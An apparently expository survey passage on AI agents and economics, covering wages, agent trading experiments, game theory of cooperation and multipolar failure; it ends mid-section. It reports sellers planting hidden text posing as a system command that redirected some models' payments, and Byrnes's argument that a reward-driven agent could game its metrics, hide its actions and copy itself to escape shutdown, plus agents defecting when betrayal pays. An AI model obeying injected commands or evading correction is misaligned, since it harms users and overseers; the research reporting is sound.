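A modern planner could collect far more data than the statistics offices of 1945, perhaps by having an AI system read every invoice and sensor directly. This weakens Hayek's point about statistics but doesn't solve the planner's problem, because the same technology would make the economy harder to know. If Javed is right that no system can model others as complex as itself, a planner facing millions of capable agents would be about as ignorant as one facing millions of people. This argument fails if one system becomes far more capable than all the others.

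Hayek's argument, like Sutton's point about diverse goals, does little to refute the case for a cap on computing power. Under a cap, the price of computing would rise and its users would economise, as users of tin do when its price rises. Prices also reflect only the costs that buyers and sellers bear, so a market price for AI services would leave out the danger those services pose to bystanders.

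### What trade presupposes

All this assumes that the agent's time is scarce. The agent buys a repair because doing it itself would take ten minutes away from writing reports. For software, the scarce resource is usually computing power, and an agent with as much of it as it could use would have no reason to pay anybody for anything it could do itself.

Trade also requires secure possession. The person can sell a repair only if the agent can't seize his workshop, and an agent strong enough to take what it wants may gain more by doing so than by paying.

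Promises matter too, because most exchanges take time. In the Foresight Institute chapter, Bob considers paying an anonymous Alice 10 shekels for a gourd that she promises to deliver. Once she has the money, she has no reason to send the gourd. Bob foresees this and keeps his money, so both lose a deal they wanted. He can solve this by putting the shekels in escrow, where a third party or a program holds them until Alice proves she has delivered. Human societies use contracts and reputations for the same purpose.

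### A gain may not be a living

Even when all these conditions hold, the person in the example can earn at most 4 reports' worth an hour, by trading two repairs at the top rate of 2 reports each. This maximum would stay the same if the agent became a hundred times faster at both tasks, because the agent would still give up 2 reports for each repair it did itself. The maximum would rise if the agent got faster only at reports and fall if it got faster only at repairs.

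Whether 4 reports an hour is a good wage depends on what they buy. If a day's food costs 10 reports, the person can earn it in two and a half hours. But if agents multiply and their owners buy up land and energy for data centres until a day's food costs 60 reports, he would have to work fifteen hours for it, even though each trade would still leave him better off than no trade. He could not grow his own food instead, because land would cost more too.

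The assumption that the agent's time is scarce is even weaker. If anyone can start another copy of the agent and run it for $3 an hour, competition among the owners will push the price of a repair down to 50 cents and the price of a report down to 25 cents. The person still has a comparative advantage in repairs and still earns the highest income that the theory allows him, the value of 4 reports an hour, but that is now one dollar.

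Barnett (2025), in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, makes this objection in a more general form. He wrote for Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, and by AGI, or artificial general intelligence, he means technology that can replace people in every kind of work. He starts from a standard formula for an economy's output:

Y = A · Lᵃ · Kᵇ

Here Y is output, L is labour, K is capital such as factories and roads, and A is the level of technology. The exponents a and b are positive and add up to less than 1 when production also needs something that nobody can make more of, such as land. In a competitive market the wage equals the output that one more worker adds:

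wage = a · A · Lᵃ⁻¹ · Kᵇ

Because a is less than 1, more labour means a lower wage, and an AGI counts as labour. For illustration, suppose a is 0.6 and b is 0.3. If AGIs multiplied the labour force by a hundred and nothing else changed, the wage would fall to 16% of its old level. If capital also grew a hundredfold, the wage would fall to 63% of its old level, since land would still be fixed.

In the second case, technology would have to become only about 60% more productive to make up the loss, which seems modest for an economy with a hundred times as many workers, many of them researchers. Barnett accepts that technological progress could keep wages rising for many years, but he expects the effect to run out because technology has physical limits. Growth of 1% a year for 30,000 years would multiply productivity by about 10¹²⁹, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.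 Once technology stopped improving, fixed resources would determine wages, as they did before the Industrial Revolution, when population growth kept pushing wages back to subsistence. Hunger set a floor then, because the number of workers fell when wages dropped below subsistence. AGIs would remove that floor, since they could keep working for whatever it costs to power them.

He puts the chance that human wages fall below subsistence at about one in three before 2045 and two in three before 2125, though he acknowledges that these are guesses. The formula treats an hour of machine work as a perfect substitute for an hour of human work. That assumption would fail if customers insisted on a human nurse or musician, or if laws reserved some jobs for people. He allows for both in his estimates.

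### How economists reply

The best-known reply is the economist Noah Smith's essay *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, which he published on Noahpinion in 2024 and republished in 2026. Smith assumes that AI will be better than people at everything, but argues that good jobs could survive because computing power, however plentiful, is finite, so somebody has to decide what to use it for. Suppose a given amount of computing power produces $1,000 of value in an hour as a doctor and $2,000 as an electrical engineer, while a human doctor produces $200. Using the AI as a doctor would produce $1,000 less than using it as an engineer, so the human gets the doctor's job.

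The same reasoning changes the wage in the earlier example. If copies of the agent are scarce, their owners will charge what a copy could earn elsewhere, not the $3 it costs to run. At $300 an hour for a copy, a repair costs $50 and the person earns $100 an hour. Whether he earns $100 or $1 therefore depends on how the supply of agents compares with the amount of valuable work for them. Econlib's *AI and Comparative Advantage* makes a similarly optimistic case, on the grounds that people are short of time and AI is short of computing power. Smith adds that a society with more AI is richer and demands more, which keeps pushing up the value of computing power. Barnett points out that the world's computing power doubles every few years, far faster than anyone could double America's railways.

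The two positions are closer than they seem, because Smith concedes the point about shared resources. Horses kept their comparative advantage in pulling things after the motor car arrived. Their numbers still collapsed, because they needed urban land and human care that had more profitable uses. People and AI both need energy, so if owners of AI could turn energy straight into more AI, they might bid up energy prices until others could not afford food. Smith doubts that they can, because chip production has its own bottlenecks. A rule of thumb called Rock's Law holds that the cost of a chip factory doubles every four years. Energy prices, by contrast, have changed little over time.

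If the market goes wrong, Smith expects governments to limit the resources that AI uses or to tax its owners. He introduces the 2026 version of his essay as a case for some legal limit on data centres, though perhaps not a hard cap. Sutton opposes such limits, but by Smith's argument a limit might keep trade with AI worthwhile for ordinary people.

Redistribution could work even if wages collapsed. If AI made an economy ten times as large, a 10% tax would raise as much as the whole economy used to produce. *On Comparative Advantage and AGI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, similarly suggests that people may need an income from something other than work, since no economic law guarantees enough well-paid jobs. The difficulty is political. Smith thinks that societies don't let a few people own everything while the rest starve. Yet he also mentions the famine that killed millions in India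 in the late nineteenth century, which the growing of cash crops for distant buyers probably made worse. And a government can tax the owners of AI only as long as it is stronger than they are, which *AI-Enabled Coups* does not take for granted.

People could also live on what they own. If copies of an agent are cheap, agents will earn little above their running costs, and most of the income will go to whoever owns the things that stay scarce, such as land, power stations and chip factories. At present, most people own very little of what AI needs, so ownership would not protect them. Human company may also stay scarce. *What Remains Scarce After AGI* (2026), an interview with the economists Alex Imas and Phil Trammell, opens with the "relational sector" as a candidate, meaning work that customers value partly because a person does it.

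This last reply assumes that people own the AI. Smith worries in the Noahpinion essay that AI might one day demand to own itself, and Sutton suggests that people may come to regard some agents as citizens, who normally keep what they earn. The freer the agents are, the less of their income reaches people automatically, and the more people depend on their own wages or on taxes that the agents would have to accept.

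### AI agents as traders

Researchers have begun to test whether AI agents can find gains from trade. The agents in these tests are language models trading on someone's instructions, so the results are evidence of their trading skill but provide little evidence about agents with their own goals.

*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025), a Microsoft study, simulated a market in which AI assistants bought meals or building work for imaginary customers from AI agents representing businesses. The smaller version had 33 customers and 99 businesses, and the larger had 100 customers and 300 businesses. Each customer wanted up to three items and one or two extras, such as outdoor seating. If a purchase met every requirement, the customer gained twice the average price of the items, minus what they paid. If anything was missing, the customer gained nothing and still lost the money.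 The researchers measured welfare by adding up these results.

Given the three best-matching businesses, assistants running OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the highest possible welfare. When the assistants had to search for themselves, results were worse, but the leading commercial models still did better than a buyer who picked the cheapest business with the right menu. They did so by asking about things the menu left out, so conversation between agents created some of the gains that the theory predicts.

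As the number of search results rose from 3 to 100, welfare fell by 4.3% with GPT-4o, by 44% with GPT-5 (run with minimal reasoning), and by 65.4% with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a few businesses however many they found. Every model favoured the first offer it received, choosing it 60% to 100% of the time and the third offer hardly ever. This gave the fastest business an advantage of 10 to 30 times over slower ones. In such a market, a restaurant gains more from a quick reply than from better food, and a lower price that arrives second has almost no effect, so prices can't guide trade as Hayek expected.

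Bansal and colleagues also tested dishonest sellers. Some businesses advertised fake awards or invented reviews, some spread scare stories about rivals, and some hid text in their descriptions that looked like a system command to buy from them. Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted almost all of these tactics. GPT-4o and two small open models, whose weights anyone can download, often sent every payment to the business with the hidden command.

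All these models are at least a year old, and newer ones may do better, but the problem has not gone away. *PriceBench* (2026), a test of what AI booking agents prefer, treats the bias towards first offers as something a model must overcome before anyone can tell what it prefers.

*Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs* (Struski, Swistak and colleagues, September 2026) tested more recent models and compared them with people. It repeated an experiment that the economist Vernon Smith published in 1962. Eleven buyers and eleven sellers traded a single good in a double auction, the system that most stock exchanges use, in which buyers raise their bids and sellers lower their asking prices until a bid and an asking price match. Each trader knew only its own price limit, which was between $0.75 and $3.25. If the market worked perfectly, six units would change hands in each round at about $2.

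Human traders came close to this within five rounds, and by the last one their prices typically differed from $2 by only 3.5%. None of the AI markets matched them. In the best one, made up of GPT-5.4 mini agents, prices differed from $2 by 11.7% in the last round. That market achieved 79% to 91% of the possible gains, compared with 58% to 83% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 36% to 67% for the full GPT-5.4.

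The larger GPT model did badly because its agents haggled too hard. They improved their offers one cent at a time and waited for the gap to close, and the round often ended before they had made a deal. Struski and colleagues allowed 300 turns in each round and acknowledge that a higher limit might have produced more trades. They also warn against concluding that smaller models are better traders in general, since they did not design the experiment to test that.

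How much agents gain from trade depends on the rules of the market. In *Artificial Institutions* (2026), the same AI agents traded under several sets of rules. They did best in a call market, which collects all the bids and offers and settles them together, achieving 88.6% of the possible gains. Their gains were about 17 percentage points lower in a double auction and about 32 points lower in one-to-one bargaining. Buyers took 83.7% of the gains when sellers posted the prices, but only 14.3% when buyers posted them. One-to-one bargaining, which produced the smallest gains, most resembles agents dealing freely with one another. The call market needs an operator, although the operator has no say in what the traders want.

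In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), the company gave 69 employees $100 each and had its Claude models buy and sell the employees' belongings for them, without human approval once trading started. The agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total. The employees rated the deals as fair on average, and 46% said they would pay for such a service. The conditions were easy, since the employees were trading with colleagues and spending the company's money.

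Even so, the agents sometimes lacked the kind of knowledge that Hayek wrote about. Each had learned its owner's preferences in an interview of less than ten minutes. One bought its owner a snowboard identical to the one he already had.

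## How repeated dealing and punishment sustain cooperation

Escrow would let Bob buy Alice's gourd without trusting her. People who expect to deal with each other again often don't need escrow, because a seller who takes the money and doesn't deliver loses every later sale to that buyer. Sutton's hope for cooperation without a single authority relies heavily on expectations like these. Game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what others decide, shows when such expectations are strong enough to sustain cooperation.

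### The prisoner's dilemma

The standard model of the problem is the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect without knowing the other's choice. A player who defects breaks an arrangement that benefits all parties for their own gain.

| | Bob cooperates | Bob defects |
|---|---|---|
| Alice cooperates | 3 points each | Alice 0, Bob 5 |
| Alice defects | Alice 5, Bob 0 | 1 point each |

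Alice scores more by defecting whatever Bob does. She gets 5 instead of 3 if he cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if he defects. Bob is in the same position, so if both care only about their own points, they both defect and score 1 each, although they would have scored 3 each by cooperating.

This changes if they play repeatedly. Suppose each player cooperates until the other defects and never cooperates again after that. The discount factor, d, is the weight, from 0 to 1, that an agent gives to the next round's payoff relative to this round's. Unbroken cooperation is then worth

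3 + 3d + 3d² + … = 3 / (1 − d)

A player who defects gets 5 once and 1 in every later round:

5 + d + d² + … = 5 + d / (1 − d)

Cooperation is worth at least as much as defection when 3 ≥ 5(1 − d) + d, which simplifies to

d ≥ (5 − 3) / (5 − 1) = 0.5

The discount factor depends on both an agent's patience and the chance that the players will meet again. If an agent counts a point in the next round as worth 0.95 now, and there is an 80% chance of another meeting, its discount factor is 0.95 × 0.8 = 0.76, which is high enough for it to cooperate.

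Above the threshold, however, cooperation is rational only with a partner who also cooperates. In *CoopEval*, a study of what makes AI agents cooperate, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) prove that repetition makes mutual cooperation possible for selfish players, but note that constant defection by everyone is also stable, because nobody gains by being the only one to cooperate. Agents can therefore distrust one another even when cooperation would benefit them all. Repeated dealing also lets rival sellers keep their prices high at their customers' expense.

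### Copies, new names and lost records

The threshold of 0.5 assumes that a victim always knows who cheated. Suppose instead that victims trace a defection to its author only with probability q, and otherwise go on trusting everyone. A cheat gains 2 points now. If caught, it loses 2 points in every later round, which is worth 2d / (1 − d) today. Cooperation is therefore the better choice when

q × 2d / (1 − d) ≥ 2, or d ≥ 1 / (1 + q)

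The threshold discount factor is still 0.5 if victims trace every defection, but it rises to 0.8 if they trace only one in four, so the agent with a discount factor of 0.76 will cheat.

AI agents can lower q in ways that people cannot. Suppose four identical copies of an agent sell the same service and one cheats a customer. If the customer can't tell them apart and refuses to deal with one at random, the guilty copy has a one-in-four chance of being punished. The customer could refuse to deal with all four, which would deter cheating and give each copy a reason to watch the others, but would punish three agents for what one did. If all four copies earn money for the same owner, the customer doesn't need to identify the guilty one, because the owner loses the same amount whichever copy loses the business.

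That works only if the owner can't bring the refused copy back under a new name. An agent that can shed its record and immediately regain full trust has in effect reduced q to zero, and then no agent with a discount factor below 1 will cooperate. Communities can protect themselves by making newcomers earn trust. If nobody cooperates with a new name for its first two rounds, a cheat that starts again loses 2d + 2d², which outweighs the 2 points it gained if its discount factor d is at least about 0.62. One round of distrust would not be enough. But honest newcomers also go two rounds without cooperation, which would be a heavy burden in an economy where people start thousands of new agents every day. This is one reason some people propose giving agents lasting identities.

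Punishment also depends on memory. A customer who forgets three out of every four cheats deters cheating no better than one who can trace only one cheat in four. Many language-model agents start each task with no record of the last one unless a developer stores it, so whoever keeps the records has some power over which agents the others trust.

Cooperation can also unravel if the players know when their dealings will end. If round 100 is the last, neither player can be punished later for defecting in it. Both can foresee this, so neither has a reason to cooperate in round 99 either, and the same reasoning applies to every round back to the first. To avoid this, Tewolde and colleagues let chance decide after each round whether there would be another. Many AI agents will have a known end date, because they will work under fixed-length contracts or run on a model with an announced retirement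 date. A successor could take over the old agent's reputation, but this would restrain the old agent only if it cared about how the successor fared.

### Axelrod's tournaments

Around 1980 the political scientist Robert Axelrod tested which strategies do well against a mixture of opponents. He invited game theorists to submit programs to play the prisoner's dilemma, with the payoffs given above, for 200 rounds. Each of the 14 entries played every other entry, a copy of itself, and a program that chose at random. The psychologist Anatol Rapoport submitted the winner, tit for tat, which cooperates in the first round and then copies its opponent's previous move. It averaged 504 points a game, while two players who always cooperate would each score 600. The top eight places went to the eight entries that were never the first to defect.

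Axelrod then held a second tournament with an uncertain number of rounds. It drew 62 entries from people who knew how the first had ended, and tit for tat won again. He also simulated what would happen if programs multiplied in proportion to their scores. One program that looked for weak opponents and exploited them grew at first, but it declined once those opponents died out. Tit for tat became the most common program.

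Tit for tat never scores more than its opponent in a single match. It won Axelrod's tournaments because it got more cooperation from its opponents, and it might not have won against a different set of them. If one of two tit-for-tat players defects by accident, they take turns punishing each other, and each player's average score falls from 3 points a round to 2.5. A version that sometimes forgives can end this cycle, which would help agents that misread one another's messages.

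The programs could not lie about who they were, leave a match or take points by force. Axelrod kept the scores and applied the rules, so the programs cooperated without a ruler, but they relied on an institution he provided.

### Shared resources without a central authority

Tit for tat is much less useful in a large group. If fifty farmers share an irrigation canal and one takes too much water, the others can't retaliate in kind without hurting everybody. The ecologist Garrett Hardin argued in 1968 that the users of an open pasture would ruin it, and that society had to choose between private ownership and some form of coercion. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom showed in *Governing the Commons* (1990) that users could often provide the coercion themselves.

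In the Swiss village of Törbel, a rule from 1517 barred anyone from sending more cows to the summer pasture than he could feed through the winter. A village official fined those who broke it and kept half of each fine. Around Valencia in Spain, farmers take turns drawing water from a canal, so the next in line has good reason to watch the one before. The water users elect farmers to a court that meets weekly to judge disputes. At Alanya in Turkey, fishermen drew lots for fishing spots and moved along by one spot each day. If someone took another's spot, its rightful user would be there to object.

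In all three places, users can easily spot a cheat, so q is high. Ostrom found that arrangements that lasted for generations also tended to have clear limits on who could use the resource, rules that users could help change, and monitors who were users or answered to them. Penalties usually began small and rose with repeated offences. She thought a small fine could be enough because most people will keep a rule as long as they believe that others are keeping it and that somebody would notice cheating.

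This is better evidence for Sutton than the success of markets, because it shows people with conflicting interests making and enforcing rules with little help from a central authority. But Ostrom also studied failures, such as Bodrum, elsewhere on the Turkish coast, where fishermen failed to limit their catch after many newcomers arrived. Her main cases involved between 50 and 15,000 people, most of whom expected their children to depend on the same land or water. Few of them could leave, and none could return under a new identity. The arrangements were also more likely to last where outside governments recognised the users' right to organise.

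### Language models that share a lake

*Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) presents a similar problem for AI agents, called GovSim. Five agents share a lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish. Each month they choose their catches privately, see what the others took, and talk. The remaining fish then double, up to the lake's limit. Together the agents can take 50 tons a month indefinitely, but if the stock falls below 5 tons, the fish die out. Other versions use a pasture and a polluted river.

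Most of the 15 models tested never kept the resource alive for twelve months. OpenAI's GPT-4o did best, succeeding in 53% of runs. Much of the failure came from poor foresight. When asked to choose a catch on their own, the models picked a sustainable one at most 30% of the time. When the researchers gave the agents a sentence explaining that the stock would shrink if everyone took more than the sustainable amount, the resource lasted four months longer on average. Conversation also helped, as agents that could not talk overused the resource by 22%.

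In another experiment, four GPT-4o agents fished together for three months before a newcomer joined with instructions to maximise its own profit. The success rate fell from 53% to 33%. In some runs the others persuaded the newcomer to take less, but they could punish it only with words or by overfishing themselves.

In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, Rehm (2026) let newer models govern themselves. The agents wrote laws as short computer programs and voted on them, and the software applied those that won a majority. A law could cap catches, fine offenders, share out money or expel a member. Rehm tested eight models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Mini and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, with five runs each. When fish were plentiful, the share of communities that lasted twelve rounds without anyone starving rose from 52.5% to 75%. This evidence is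 encouraging but weak, because the difference is no longer statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons.

Lawmaking helped very little when the lake shrank until it could feed only four of the five agents. Only 2.5% of communities with laws avoided starvation, and none without laws did. Agents often proposed expelling someone, but when voters could see whom a law would expel, it passed only 1.6% of the time. One model, Qwen 3.5 122B, voted for expulsion rules it had proposed 85% of the time when the rule turned out to remove another agent, but only 3% of the time when it removed the model itself.

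Rehm also let one agent pass laws without a vote. This raised the success rate to 15%, but the increase was not statistically significant. In this small test, a shared reserve of 100 units helped more. It raised the rate to 27.5%, and nearly all the communities that succeeded with it kept all five members.

### What sanctions change

Neither test on the lake shows whether agents will punish a cheat at their own expense, when everyone would prefer somebody else to do it. Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Corrupted by Reasoning*, studied this with an experiment that Özgür Gürerk and two colleagues had run on people in 2006. Seven agents running on the same model played 15 rounds. In each round, every agent received 20 tokens and chose how many to put into a common pot. The researchers multiplied the pot by 1.6 and divided it equally, so each token contributed returned 1.6 tokens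 to the group but only about 0.23 to the contributor.

Before contributing, each agent chose between a group with sanctions and a group without. Members of the group with sanctions could spend a token to give another member one token or take three away. Each agent would earn 52 tokens a round if everyone contributed everything, and 40 if nobody contributed.

| | Average contribution (out of 20) | Punishments per reward |
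|---|---|---|
| People (2006 experiment) | 18.3 | 1.66 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.7 | 0.06 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 0.00 |
| o3-mini, high reasoning effort | 12.6 | 0.88 |
| o3-mini, low reasoning effort | 9.3 | 0.22 |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 0.60 |

Models that answered directly contributed more than OpenAI's o1 and o3-mini, which reason at length before answering. People sustained cooperation mainly by punishing, whereas the most cooperative models relied on rewards and almost never punished. Those models encountered few cheaters, so the experiment can't show how well rewards alone would sustain cooperation against a determined cheater.

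o3-mini contributed more when it reasoned harder, although Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues conclude that reasoning damages cooperation. The model also earned less. At high effort, its agents averaged about 37 tokens a round, less than they would have earned if nobody had contributed. Without sanctions, the same contributions would have earned them about 47. Punishment accounts for the difference, because each punishment destroys the token spent on it and three of the punished agent's. This was a single run, but it shows that agents can punish so much that they lose everything they gained by cooperating.

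### Whether stronger models cooperate more

According to the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 cooperated more than people in the repeated prisoner's dilemma and forgave occasional defections, but Llama 3 exploited any opponent that didn't always cooperate. More recent results are also mixed. *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports a bias towards cooperation in 10 of 12 combinations of model and prompt across four newer models. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026) describes tasks in which agents lost nothing by helping, yet more capable models sometimes helped less than weaker ones. Very small rewards for helping changed this.

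In the most useful comparison, Tewolde and colleagues put six models through four dilemmas, including the prisoner's dilemma and a game like the common pot, and told each model to maximise its own points. The models included GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. When the models played each game only once, the newer ones almost always defected, while the older GPT-4o cooperated about half the time except in the common-pot game.

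The researchers then changed the rules of the games. In some, the same partners met repeatedly, with an 80% chance of another round. In others, the partners changed each round but could see one another's records. Players could also let a mediator choose for them, or sign a contract to pay one another depending on what each did. The models designed and voted on the mediators and contracts. In the table, 0% means everyone defected and 100% means everyone cooperated. The last column shows a simulation in which models with higher scores became more common.

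| Rules | Gains from cooperation achieved | After successful models spread |
|---|---|---|
| Playing once | 7% | 2% |
| Same partner, repeatedly | 59% | 99% |
| New partners with visible records | 32% | Not calculated |
| The same, plus the records of past partners' partners | 23% | Not calculated |
| Mediator | 70% | 100% |
| Contracts | 80% | 100% |

So stronger models follow their instructions and the payoffs more closely than weaker ones, defecting when defection pays and mostly cooperating when the rules make cooperation worthwhile. GPT-4o, the most generous model when a game was played once, had the lowest average score under both mediation and contracts. Sustainable fishing in GovSim also required stronger models, because a selfish agent needs foresight to see that it should leave fish for next month.

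The results for visible records are worse for Sutton's position. In a large economy agents will often meet strangers, so cooperation has to rely on records of past behavior instead of repeated dealing. The models cooperated less with partners who had cooperated in the previous round than with partners who had no history. With changing partners, the models also cooperated more when another round was less likely, the opposite of what the formula predicts.

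Longer memories may not help agents cooperate. In one dilemma in *The Memory Curse* (2026), OpenAI's small open model GPT-OSS-20B cooperated 87% of the time with no record of past rounds, 99% with a record of one round and 25% with a record of eighty, while Google's Gemma-3-12B cooperated almost every time at every memory length. Agents need a record to punish cheating, but a long record can also give a model more past cheating to retaliate against or more material to misread.

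### Whether Sutton's agents would go on cooperating

The evidence supports Sutton's remark that agents will not cooperate if they develop where cooperation doesn't benefit them. Tewolde and colleagues cite earlier studies in which programs that learned independently by trial and error tended to end up defecting in one-off dilemmas. But Sutton's argument also requires that agents that learn to cooperate where it benefits them keep cooperating when circumstances change.

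Steven Byrnes (2025), in *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, argues that they would not. Byrnes researches how to give learning agents good motives. He was responding to a chapter by Sutton and David Silver, a leading reinforcement-learning researcher, that suggests building an agent's reward from things people can measure. A fitness agent's reward might combine the user's heart rate, sleep and steps, and the user's satisfaction would adjust how much each one counts.

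Byrnes objects that an agent could earn such rewards without doing what the user wants. It could attach the step counter to a paint shaker, or force the user to report satisfaction. Developers today can switch off a misbehaving agent and change its reward, but a sufficiently good planner would foresee this, hide what it was doing and copy itself somewhere safe.

He also explains why cooperation might be shallow in such an agent. Most people keep agreements partly because they are born with an intrinsic wish to fit in and an intrinsic concern for others. Language models pick up similar behaviour by imitating human writing, and he thinks their apparent kindness is mostly real. An agent that learns chiefly from its own reward would have neither source of kindness unless somebody designed a reward that provided it, which nobody yet knows how to do. He expects such an agent to cooperate in the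 95% of situations where this serves its interests and to betray people in the other 5%.

In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, an agent could switch suddenly from cooperating to cheating. Suppose it earns 3 points a round by cooperating and has a discount factor of 0.9. If its partners stop trusting it, it loses 2 points a round from the next round on, a loss worth 18 points to it now. It will therefore refuse every chance to earn 5 points by cheating, which is only 2 more than it gets by cooperating. But it will cheat if doing so once would bring it 22 points, and even a thousand earlier rounds of cooperation would not warn its partners.

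Byrnes makes the same point with the European conquest of the Americas. Europeans could have profited by trading with Native Americans, but many profited more by killing or enslaving them and taking their land. Europeans often later broke their treaties with Native Americans who had helped or allied with them.

Sutton could reply that an economy works even if some of its members are like this. A bank doesn't need to know which clerks are honest, because it limits how much money each can reach and counts it every evening. Good institutions can similarly keep the largest possible theft below 21 points. The reply is strong as long as no agent or group of agents can overpower the institution. But it also implies that people must limit what the agents can do, which brings back some of the control that Sutton wants to avoid.

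Sutton might also hope that cooperation becomes a habit. Byrnes notes that what an agent learns to value can differ from its reward, as when people avoid an addictive drug they know would feel good. An agent that has long benefited from cooperating might similarly come to value cooperation for its own sake. But Sutton wants agents that never stop learning, and such an agent could lose the habit once cooperation stopped benefiting it. Byrnes thinks there is probably a reward that would make an agent truly care about people, and he is looking for one. Finding it would be a success for alignment, which Sutton has criticised.

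None of the experiments above tests this directly. Their agents were language models, which Byrnes thinks are safer in this respect than the agents Sutton wants to build, and none of the games offered an opportunity big enough to end the relationship for good.

### Whether competition preserves cooperative values

Beren Millidge thinks that AIs competing with one another might develop something like human kindness. Some writers fear that such competition would instead destroy every value except the drive to acquire resources, because agents that spent anything on kindness would lose to those that did not. In *Transcript of Beren Millidge’s Keynote at The Post-AGI Workshop*, a talk from December 2025, Millidge points out that human kindness itself evolved under fierce competition. Groups that cooperate beat individuals who fight alone, and many human feelings help to hold such groups together.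 Anger, for example, makes people punish cheats even when they lose something by doing so.

He expects this only under certain conditions:

- Agents have roughly equal power, so that a coalition can restrain any one of them.
- They can gain from dealing with one another.
- Defection and deception are possible, and agents can police them.
- Agents remember past dealings and have reputations.
- They can communicate well.
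- They cannot calculate the best move in every situation.

The last condition bears directly on Byrnes's objection. In Millidge's account, a rule such as "do not steal" is a shortcut for creatures who can't work out when stealing would benefit them. An agent that could always work this out would not need the rule.

Millidge doubts whether AIs will meet all of these conditions. The gap between the strongest AI and the rest might become very large, although he points out that an agent stronger than any other may still be weaker than all the others together. AIs might also merge instead of trading, or read one another's internal workings, which would make cheating very hard. Two agents that each cared about only one thing would have much less to trade than people do.

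Critics reply that selfish agents that copy themselves quickly would exploit cooperative ones, including people. People often cooperate even when it isn't in their interest, which works well enough with other people but makes them easy targets for such agents.

Whether the critics are right depends largely on whether records follow the agents. Suppose a population contains players who always defect and players who use tit for tat, and each pair plays ten rounds. Two tit-for-tat players score 30 each. A defector scores 14 against a tit-for-tat player, who scores 9, and two defectors score 10 each. With these scores, tit-for-tat players do better on average once they make up more than about 6% of the population. If agents then multiply in proportion to their scores, the defectors die out, and fast copying would only make this happen sooner.

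The result reverses if each pair plays only one round, or if defectors can change their names after every round. A defector then outscores a cooperator whatever the mix of the two, so fast copying spreads defection. In the simulation by Tewolde and colleagues, the spread of successful models raised cooperation from 59% to 99% when partners met repeatedly but cut it from 7% to 2% when they met once. However, the population contained only six models, none of them built to cheat.

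Copying agents can also favour cheats by making new names easy to get and bringing many strangers into the market. This can happen within hours, whereas Törbel's villagers had generations to adjust their rules. Even where tit for tat wins, it protects only those who can notice that an agent has cheated them and can refuse it something it wants. Agents could keep their promises to one another and still have no reason to keep promises to people who can do neither.

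## Coordination failure among competing agents

Refusing to deal with cheats does not prevent coordination failures. In these, every agent may keep its promises and still end up with an outcome that all of them dislike, because none can improve it by acting alone. Bank runs and overfishing are examples. AI agents could fail in the same way if competition pushes each of them to take less care, or if they react to one another faster than anyone can interrupt. Having many agents can also be dangerous if a mistake by any one of them is enough to harm everyone.

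### Races to cut care

Two agents can produce a bad service even when both want it to be good. In *AI Agents May Cooperate Better If They Don't Resemble Us*, the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer describes a game in which each agent supplies one part of a service and chooses its quality, from 0 to 100 in steps of 10. The service is only as good as its worse part, so each agent scores the lower of the two qualities. The agent that chose the lower quality gets 22 extra points, as if it had saved some effort, and if the qualities are equal, each agent gets 11. Here are the scores for the highest quality choices, with A's score first.

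| | B chooses 100 | B chooses 90 | B chooses 80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A chooses 100 | 111, 111 | 90, 112 | 80, 102 |
| A chooses 90 | 112, 90 | 101, 101 | 80, 102 |
| A chooses 80 | 102, 80 | 102, 80 | 91, 91 |

If both agents choose 100, A can gain a point by dropping to 90, because it loses 10 points of quality and its bonus rises by 11. B's best response is then 80, and the same reasoning lowers their choices step by step until both choose 0 and score 11 each. Neither can then improve its score alone, since raising one part leaves the service at 0 and forfeits the bonus. Neither would cut quality by 20 from a shared level, because it would lose more than it gained, but they still reach 0 through small cuts that each benefit the agent making them.

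Repeated interaction can stop cooperation from breaking down if each agent sees what the other is doing. AI developers see their rivals' products, but they rarely see how carefully those rivals tested them.

The AI researcher Andrew Critch thinks a whole economy could suffer this kind of failure. His 2021 essay *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* describes scenarios of human extinction that no single person or machine causes. In one, companies hand their management over to AI, and then the rest of their work, because those that automate fastest win the most business. The automated mines, factories and builders come to trade mainly with one another, forming a "production web" that needs nothing from anyone outside it. Each company pursues its own goal and makes a profit, but together they use up farmland, drinking water and finally breathable air,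 which people need and machines do not. By the time people want to stop them, too much depends on the web for anyone to shut it down.

Critch calls the pressure behind such stories a "robust agent-agnostic process". He defines it as a process that is "not particularly sensitive to which agents carry out which parts", and gives wars and economies as obvious examples. If one company in the web spent money to keep water clean, it would lose orders to a company that did not, and the web would carry on without it. Giving that company's AI better goals would therefore change very little.

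Critch's story has a gap. A company that does what its shareholders want could trade in the production web, earn as much as the others, and spend its profits on what its shareholders need, including air. For everyone to die, either care must be so expensive that careful companies go bankrupt before they can act, or the owners must each wait for somebody else to pay. Governments have dealt with versions of the second problem through taxes and pollution laws, so the story is worrying mainly for an economy that governments can no longer regulate. Nobody has observed such an economy, and the essay only offers scenarios, but they do refute the idea that a catastrophe requires someone malicious.

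### What winning an audience does to a model

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, looked for a smaller version of this effect in language models. (Moloch is a common nickname for destructive competition.) They had two small open models, Alibaba's Qwen3-8B and Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, write sales pitches for products listed on Amazon, statements for election candidates, and social media posts about news stories. Each model wrote competing versions of each message, and a simulated audience of 20 characters, all played by OpenAI's GPT-4o mini, picked the version it preferred and gave its reasons. El and Zou then trained the models on the winning messages and, in a second method, on the audience's reasons as well.

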